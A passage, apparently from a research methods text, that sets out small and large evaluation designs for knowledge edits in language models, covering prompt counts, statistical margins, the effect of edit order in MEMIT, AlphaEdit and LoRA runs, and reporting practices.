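| Models | One, before and after editing | At least two, before and after editing |
| Number and order of edits | As in the intended use | Several batch sizes and three orders |
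| Grading | Text matching, with probe outputs read by hand | A judge that sees both answers, checked by hand on 200 outputs |
| General ability | Perplexity and one short benchmark | Several benchmarks, and random weight changes that do equal damage |

The smaller set needs six prompts for each edited fact and three for each control fact (plain, neutral and probe). Running them on both models produces 1,800 short outputs. The question to which the new answer is wrong can be a negated prompt, like those of Liu and colleagues, or a question about something else to do with the same subject. The second option avoids the trouble models have with "not".

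With failure rates like those in the worked example, testing 100 facts of each kind gives the excess to within about 12 points either way. That is enough to detect an excess of 24 points but not one of 10. Testing about 600 of each narrows the margin to 5 points.

The larger set varies the order of the edits because order alone can change the result greatly. Anand made the same 1,000 LoRA edits in Mistral-7B in three orders. The edits reduced the model's ability to tell its reliable choices from its unreliable ones, and this loss was more than three times as large in the worst order as in the best. Repeating a MEMIT or AlphaEdit run in the same order would give the same result, since both methods compute their weight changes without randomness. A published claim should also include the list of facts drawn at the start and the model's output for each one, so that other researchers can count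 joint passes and apply a different scoring rule without repeating the edits.
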